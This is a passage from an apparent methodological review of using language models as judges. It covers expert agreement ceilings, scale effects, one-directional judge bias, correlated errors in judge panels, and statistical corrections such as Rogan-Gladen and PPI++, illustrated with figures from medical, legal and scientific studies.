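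Agreement between experts can be surprisingly low, which limits how closely a model judge can match them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, who decided whether chatbots' replies met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Because they gave a pass 77% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and their kappa works out at a little under 0.4. GPT-4.1's macro F1 with the physicians was 0.709, within the range of 0.57 to 0.73 that physicians reached with each other across themes.

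The physicians disagreed about as often when the medicine itself was unsettled (13.4% of cases) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). They disagreed far more often, in 28.0% of cases, when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Giving raters fuller cases may therefore increase agreement, though probably not by much, because missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

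### Measuring the ceiling

A sound study would go through these steps:

1. Recruit raters who are qualified in the subject of the rationales, and state their qualifications. The lawyers who worked on *PRBench* had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.
2. Give the raters and the judge the same rubric. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters received the exact prompt that the judge received.
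3. Hold a calibration round, in which the raters score practice items and settle what the criteria mean. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, found a kappa of 0.80 between native speakers on whether an answer to a riddle was correct, but only 0.31 on which of 13 types it belonged to, mostly because the guidelines left the types open to interpretation.
4. Hide which model wrote each rationale and how the judge scored it. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts review cases where a judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. With the judge's reasons in front of them, the experts insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. In the other cases they switched or accepted the judge's verdict as a matter of opinion.
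5. Collect at least two independent ratings of every item. With exactly two, a disagreement is a tie, so a third is useful.
6. Calculate agreement from these first ratings, separately for each criterion. Raters who have talked to each other will agree more, which would make the ceiling look too high.
7. Only then settle the disagreements, through discussion or a further expert, to produce a final score.

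The judge should be compared with individual experts as well as with their combined score. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one criterion, while two judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The paper warns that this doesn't make the judges better than the experts, since an average, like a majority vote, is easier to match than a single expert. Counting agreement with any one expert can make a judge look even better. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

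If experts can't agree on a criterion, the best option may be to drop it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) dropped its score for the soundness of validation plans, on which both the human raters and the judges had low agreement.

### The Mechanistic Fidelity Score

*Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models* (September 2026) followed several of these steps, although it had no AI judge. Five chatbots each answered 24 questions in four languages, producing 480 explanations of how certain immune cells behave in the linings of the gut, airways and urinary tract. Two senior clinicians from a group of 20 scored each explanation without knowing which chatbot had written it. All 20 had at least ten years' clinical experience and a recent publication in a relevant field.

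They used the Mechanistic Fidelity Score, which has six parts worth 0 to 4 points each:

| Part | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | No substantive factual errors |
| Mechanistic completeness | All the major processes the question asks about |
| Crosstalk integration | A coherent account of how the cells affect one another |
| Tissue and disease specificity | An explanation that fits the tissue and disease in question |
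| Protective–pathogenic duality | When the same cells protect the body and when they harm it |
| Evidence fidelity | Confidence in proportion to the evidence |

The clinicians did distinguish between the parts, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash's explanations an average of 3.11 for factual accuracy but only 1.85 for crosstalk. An expert can therefore find the facts in an explanation mostly right and still think poorly of its mechanism. Having a judge score with the same rubric could show whether it also separates the two.

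Each language had its own panel of clinicians, and agreement on the total score varied widely between panels:

| Panel | Clinicians | Krippendorff's alpha | Average difference between two ratings (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0.856 | 2.26 |
| Traditional Chinese | 6 | 0.735 | 1.88 |
| Japanese | 2 | 0.487 | 0.62 |
| Simplified Chinese | 8 | 0.305 | 5.15 |

The two Japanese raters gave almost identical scores, yet their alpha is the second lowest. Alpha measures disagreement relative to the spread of the scores, which was small because these raters scored nearly everything close to the maximum. A judge's agreement with people can look low for the same reason. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.812 with people on whether two records described the same thing. But among the pairs that matched, the three judges' correlations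 with the human scores were only 0.228 to 0.412. People had given all of these pairs high scores, which left little variation for a judge to track.

Pooling the ratings from all four panels gives an alpha of 0.709, well above the average of about 0.60 for the individual panels. Part of the difference is probably due to the pooling itself. The Japanese panel gave an average of about 22 points and the Simplified Chinese panel about 13. Because both ratings of an explanation came from the same panel, this gap counts as a difference between explanations and raises the pooled alpha, even if one panel was just harsher.

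The study doesn't describe a calibration round, though one might have helped the Simplified Chinese panel most, and it averaged the two ratings instead of settling disagreements. It also reports agreement only for the total score, so anyone testing GPT-4o's factual scores against these clinicians would not know how closely the clinicians agreed about the facts. The explanations also wouldn't show whether a judge can catch a critical error in a mechanism, because no clinician definitely identified one.

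### How the scale changes the verdict

In *RECITE*, GPT-4o agreed with Ro and Abbasi-Asl's experts on the five-level scale about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.694). On yes-or-no marks, its kappa with the experts was only 0.292.

GPT-4o's marks for the texts of four models suggest one reason:

| Texts by | Marked correct | Scored 4 | Scored 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
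| GPT-4o | 20% | 25.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 5.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% | 27.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 37.2% | 61.6% |

The share of texts GPT-4o marked as correct is close to the share it gave the top score of 4, so its two sets of ratings are less inconsistent than they first appear. It seems to have marked only near-perfect texts as correct, while an expert might also accept a text with minor differences. The choice of scale also affects which model ranks first, since Llama-3.1-70B is first of these four on the yes-or-no marks and last on the share of texts scored 3 or 4.

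Different thresholds alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose a judge and an expert give every text the same score from 0 to 4, but the expert accepts the 75% that score 3 or 4, while the judge accepts only the 25% that score 4. They agree on half of the yes-or-no marks, and chance would give 37.5%, so their kappa is 0.20. Ro and Abbasi-Asl don't report the experts' yes-or-no agreement with each other, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's kappa of 0.292 is lower than the experts' kappa with each other, or by how much.

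How high agreement looks also depends on the statistic. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scored the structure of proposed laws on a five-level scale. It matched the human consensus exactly only 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between the five experts. Kappa was high because nearly all the disagreements were by a single level, and weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The lower figure is a concern only if a one-level difference would change a decision.

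*PRBench* measures how closely legal and financial experts agree with each other on yes-or-no marks, which gives a human reference point for model judges. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.605, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was lower, at 0.535. On macro F1, the experts were slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, at 0.813 to 0.802, so the safest conclusion is that GPT-4.1 roughly matched them.

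The experts' kappa is modest given how much care went into the criteria. Each criterion was supposed to test one thing and contain all the information needed to mark it, and an independent expert endorsed 93.9% of them. The kappa also counts all criteria equally, although their weights run from −10 to 10, so it can't show whether the judge and the experts disagreed about minor details or about the points that make an answer dangerous.

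### Single rationales and model averages

A judge can look much better when researchers compare its average score for each model instead of its scores for single rationales. *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026) reports both. Ten models planned experiments to work out the mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise then scored 60 of the rationales, six from each model, from 0 to 2 on two criteria. Predictive reasoning is whether the model predicts how the results would differ under each possible mechanism, and experiment design is whether the proposed experiment would test that difference. The judges were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose scores the researchers averaged. The table gives rank correlations:

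| Criterion | Compared on | Expert with expert | Judges with first expert | Judges with second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | Single rationales | 0.651 | 0.590 | 0.723 |
| Predictive reasoning | Model averages | 0.940 | 0.862 | 0.920 |
| Experiment design | Single rationales | 0.727 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Experiment design | Model averages | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.820 |

On predictive reasoning, the judges did about as well as the experts at both levels. The correlations are higher for model averages because random errors partly cancel out. If r is the correlation on single rationales, and a model's rationales are all equally good, the correlation between averages of k rationales is roughly

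r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.651 and k = 6, this gives 0.92, close to the 0.940 the experts reached. So the higher figures don't mean that anyone scored the rationales more accurately. The higher figures support using the judges to compare models, but the figures for single rationales are more relevant to a doctor or chemist deciding whether to trust one explanation.

On experiment design, the judges agreed with the experts on single rationales much less than the experts agreed with each other. On model averages, the judges' agreement with one expert came close to the agreement between the experts, and their agreement with the other exceeded it. But the experts agreed less with each other on model averages than on single rationales, and the estimate was very uncertain because it covered only ten models (95% interval −0.26 to 0.91). A paper that reported only model averages could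 claim that its judges matched the experts, even though the experts' own agreement was a weak standard.

Excluding rationales written by the judges' own models, both judges gave full marks for experiment design to 21 rationales, and each expert gave these an average of 1.95 out of 2. This is good evidence that the judges don't over-rate at the top of the scale. No rationale received a 0 for experiment design from both judges, so the study can't show whether they can identify the worst ones.

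### What expert preferences can validate

Many studies ask experts which of two texts they prefer instead of collecting scores. Hwang and colleagues (March 2026) tested what such preferences can show about a judge. Their experts ranked reports that six AI systems had written on computer science questions, with ties allowed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports on relevance, coverage of the necessary points and two aspects of their citations.

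The judge's overall scores agreed with the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time. The expert agreement rate, which serves as a ceiling for the judge, depends heavily on how ties are counted. The paper reports that it rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases in which only one expert declared a tie. That can't be right, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. Full credit for the one-sided ties would fit the figure better.

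Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences can validate a ranking of systems but not the scores of single reports. Kendall's τ between the judge and the experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. With so few systems, the ranking result can change a lot when one is left out. Removing Elicit raised τ from 0.40 to 0.70.

Preferences are even less useful for checking separate criteria. In one part of the study, the judge's coverage scores agreed with the experts' preferences only 25.0% of the time, but with the same experts' coverage scores 58.3% of the time. The experts had other reasons for their preferences, which varied from expert to expert. To show whether GPT-4o judges facts well, a study therefore has to have experts score the facts, not just pick the rationale they prefer.

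How often experts agree with the judge may also depend on how well they know the topic. When experts judged answers to questions they had written about topics they knew intimately, their combined scores agreed with the judge's 58.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for questions in or near their field. The samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, studies with less specialised raters will overstate how well a judge agrees with specialists.

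### Errors that lean one way

A judge can disagree with experts no more than they disagree with each other and still make a more harmful kind of error. Suppose the experts' scores scatter randomly around the correct score with a standard deviation of s, while the judge always scores exactly b too high. The mean squared differences are then

expert and expert: 2s²

judge and expert: s² + b²

If the judge's upward bias, b, equals the typical error in an expert's score, s, the judge looks as close to an expert as another expert would. But when scores are averaged over 100 rationales, the expert's error typically shrinks to a tenth of s, while the judge's average is still too high by b.

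The replacement test that GPT-4o passed in *LEXAM* doesn't measure whether a judge's errors are mostly in one direction. Neither does the test in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which counts a judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they gave a pass. The physicians often disagreed, but mostly about particular cases and not because some were much more lenient than others. A judge that gave a pass 20 percentage points more often than the average physician would be about three standard deviations above that average, even if its overall agreement looked ordinary.

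A judge can agree with experts as closely as they agree with each other and still be biased. The two judges that Nguyen and colleagues used, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the native speakers, who had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They were lenient towards the strongest models, and together accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. They were also harsh on valid answers that differed from the reference. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of other correct answers.

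Model judges can be more generous or harsher than human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), scores from a small judge, LLaMA-3-8B, differed from the human ratings by 27.71 points on average, and its average score was 23.04 points higher than the human average. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the judges were slightly harsher than people for widely used languages.

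Disagreement between experts also can't explain the largest gaps between GPT-4o's scores and theirs. Even in the Simplified Chinese panel, two clinicians' ratings differed by an average of 21% of the scale. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's and the committee's scores on legal provisions differed by 93% of the scale.

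## Whether newer judges, panels or statistical correction close the gap

A researcher who doesn't trust GPT-4o's factual scores can switch to a newer model, let several models vote, or keep GPT-4o and correct its average with a sample of expert labels.

### Newer judges

A newer model sometimes helps a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, agreed with people far better than GPT-4o did about the game explanations. In medicine, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared GPT-4o with the newer reasoning model o3-mini. Seven physicians had scored AI-written summaries of patients' records on nine criteria, all but one on a scale from 1 to 5. On 40 test summaries, the researchers compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of each judge:

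| Judge | Examples in the prompt | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.730 | 0.663 to 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | Five | 0.698 | 0.622 to 0.758 |
| o3-mini | None | 0.803 | 0.753 to 0.842 |
| o3-mini | Five | 0.818 | 0.772 to 0.854 |

o3-mini was closer to the physicians on almost every criterion. In one case, GPT-4o gave a summary 5 for synthesis and praised how it grouped the medical themes. The physicians' median was 2, and so was o3-mini's score, because the summary only listed loosely related statements and did not put the urgent problem first.

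o3-mini followed the physicians' judgments more closely than GPT-4o did, but these correlations can't show whether it over-rates less, because the researchers used the consistency version, which ignores a constant difference between raters. o3-mini also leaned upwards more consistently. Its scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher, and with five examples in the prompt its difference from them was statistically significant, while GPT-4o's was not.

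Other recent judges are too harsh on some cases. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one set of emergency cases, Claude agreed with the physicians 91% of the time, while the physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. But on the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, and Gemini 68%. The physicians and Gemini both gave these answers an average score of 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Testing Claude only on the emergency cases would not have revealed this problem. The figures describe whole tasks, so they don't show how well the judges check facts.

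The newest judge does not always agree most closely with experts. In *MedKIT* (2026), GPT-4o tied with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro for the highest rank correlation with two clinicians on open-ended answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

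Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, did report each criterion separately. They tested six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, on texts from a German university hospital. They then asked what would change if the judge closest to the experts replaced them. For scores from 1 to 5, this was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example ratings in its prompt. It chose a different score from the expert panel in 57.2% of cases. That is a strict measure, because a difference of one level counts in full, but the errors mostly went in one direction for each criterion. The table shows the judge's average score minus the experts':

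| Criterion | Summaries of medical reports | Summaries of nursing records |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge over-rated accuracy by more than half a point on both kinds of text. On the nursing summaries, the errors on these four criteria average −0.04, so a combined score would have almost completely hidden this over-rating.

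More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Pakull and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length. With detailed rules in the prompt, the reasoning version had a larger average error on the medical reports (1.30 points against 1.02). It also caught only 62% of the clinical errors in letters to patients. The other version caught 90% but raised more false alarms. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, caught 13% with the same prompt. The audit didn't include GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it whether these models are better or worse than GPT-4o, but it does show that a much newer judge still over-rates accuracy.

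### Why a panel repeats its members' errors

A majority vote among judges removes errors that only a minority of them make. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30 of 100 false claims. All three accept the same 20, because those mistakes are common in the text they were trained on. Each judge also accepts ten of the remaining 80, independently of the other two. A majority vote then accepts the 20 shared errors and about three others. The panel reduces false acceptances from 30 to 23, but adding more judges that make the same 20 errors cannot reduce them below 20.

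Different judges seem to share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a small decision model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets and checked how three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had scored the same 84 items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive judges from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

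Some of these "errors" are debatable. Among items that several people rated, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The texts were mostly essays, dialogues and general answers, not specialist rationales. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language-model judges gave lower scores on average than people did. The study is therefore evidence that judges share errors, but not that they share GPT-4o's tendency to overrate factual correctness. The median of the judges' scores was never significantly better than the best single judge.

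*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much a panel loses through shared errors. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In that study, nine judges had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391, making them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. As the number of judges (k) grows, the equivalent number of independent judges (k_eff) approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

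*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among judges. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous, so a researcher who treats a unanimous verdict as ten separate confirmations will be far too confident in it.

Panels of judges that discuss their scores have had mixed results. The researchers who tested o3-mini on clinical summaries also built panels in which one agent tended to score high, another tended to score low, and a third model made the final decision. The best panel, which used only o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.768, below the 0.803 of o3-mini alone with the same kind of prompt. But the panel's errors were spread more evenly above and below the physicians' scores, so it reduced the tendency to score too high. Discussion could also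 spread a mistake. In one case, both agents gave a summary 5 for organisation because they judged it to be in chronological order, and the final score was 5. The physicians' median score was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave the summary 3, because it detected that one event was out of place.

A cheaper arrangement has one judge score everything and passes only its least confident verdicts to a second judge. This can save money, but errors the first judge is confident about are not passed on, and the second judge would have repeated them anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, with the cheaper judges as the second stage, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

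### Correcting the average score

Statistical correction is an attempt to measure the judge's errors rather than prevent them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes one such method. It uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

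The method needs a sample of answers that both experts and the judge have marked as right or wrong. From this sample, the researcher calculates the judge's *sensitivity*, s, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity*, c, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge's pass rate p is made up of right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it fails to reject:

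p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

GPT-4o's verdicts on Qwen3-8B's short factual answers, from the experiment by Tu and colleagues, provide an example. Without the rationales, GPT-4o had p = 0.440, s = 0.888 and c = 0.695:

θ = (0.440 + 0.695 − 1) / (0.888 + 0.695 − 1) = 0.135 / 0.583 ≈ 0.23

GPT-4o passed 44% of the answers, but only about 23% were right. The formula was bound to give the correct result because all three rates come from the same answers, so the example shows the arithmetic but doesn't test the method.

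GPT-4o's raw pass rate is too high when a model's true accuracy is below (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), which is 73% with these error rates, and too low when it is above that.

The correction adjusts only the average score. It doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and in this example more than half of the answers GPT-4o accepted were wrong. It also treats the experts' labels as correct, so if the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high.

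### The cost of a small labelled sample

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. With n answers that only the judge has marked, m₁ right answers in the labelled sample and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the rates in the example came from a separate sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and GPT-4o then marked 500 new ones. The corrected accuracy would be 23%, give or take 14 percentage points. Even if GPT-4o marked an unlimited number of new answers, the margin would be about 12 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. If experts had instead marked 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random, without using GPT-4o, the margin would have been about 6 points.

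The correction can therefore reduce precision by more than the judge adds. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for the correction to be worthwhile, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between replies.

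To use the labels more efficiently, Lee and colleagues also suggest starting with a pilot sample of, say, ten right and ten wrong answers to see which kind the judge handles worse. The experts can then label more of that kind. In the example, their rule gives about two wrong answers for every right one. A five-point scale needs many more labels, because the researcher has to estimate how often the judge gives each score for each true score, which means 20 rates instead of two.

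The denominator, s + c − 1, matters most. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When GPT-4o saw DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales, it accepted the two almost equally often, so the denominator is about 0.10 and dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures about tenfold.

The formula can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations with AI agents that handle transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge flags nothing, the formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less, because there are no flagged defects to scale up.

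### When error rates differ between models

The labelled sample is much more useful if a researcher can reuse it for many models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reused a sample in this way, but to compare reviews of scientific papers rather than to rate models. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or not. The researchers measured its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, then used these rates to correct its results on as many as 65,704. They state that this correction assumes the error rates are the same throughout.

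GPT-4o's error rates vary with the model it judges. Without rationales, it accepted wrong answers from Qwen3-8B much more often than wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1. Using the error rates measured on Qwen3-8B to correct DeepSeek's pass rate would lower it from 52.8% to 38%. DeepSeek's true accuracy was 46.4%, so its score would go from 6 points too high to 8 points too low. The correction would still widen the measured gap between the two models from 9 points to 15, which is closer to the true gap of 23.

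Statistical correction can also make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges tested were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, s + c − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

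Fiedler also tried a method known as PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which needs expert labels for each model's own answers. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all the answers and subtracts the judge's mean signed difference from the experts on the labelled ones. PPI++ also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts say little about the experts'. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

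| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The worse model had higher raw scores, and correction with shared error rates made its apparent lead about two to three times as large. The confidence intervals also excluded the true difference, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, PPI++ came within about one point of the true difference, while correction with shared error rates was 6 to 9 points off.

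Fiedler recommends that papers report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when these rates are poor or differ between models. Researchers therefore need some expert labels for every model, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are similar across models.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

If every model needs its own labels, the remaining hope is that the judge will greatly reduce how many. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that it often can't. They considered methods that combine a random sample of expert marks with any number of the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and give the correct accuracy on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', each expert label can do the work of at most

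1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, provided that the verdicts are right at least half the time. Each label is then worth at most two. A study that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500, even if the judge marks a million answers.

If a strong model's answers are right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does. The judge's rejections are then a poor guide to how many errors the model has made. This situation is realistic for GPT-4o, which is now older than most of the models it evaluates.

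Two is also an upper limit, and the saving is often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and each label was usually worth well under two, except when strong judges marked the answers of Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In the example with Qwen3-8B, ρ² is about 0.25, so 200 expert labels would be worth about 265. For DeepSeek-V3.1's answers with their rationales, ρ² is about 0.03, so 200 labels would be worth about 206. The theorem doesn't apply to either case, because GPT-4o's verdicts were right more often than the models' answers, but GPT-4o would still have saved few labels.

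Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A good reference answer can make judging that much easier, but the lower limit is more likely to apply to claims in a rationale that no reference covers.
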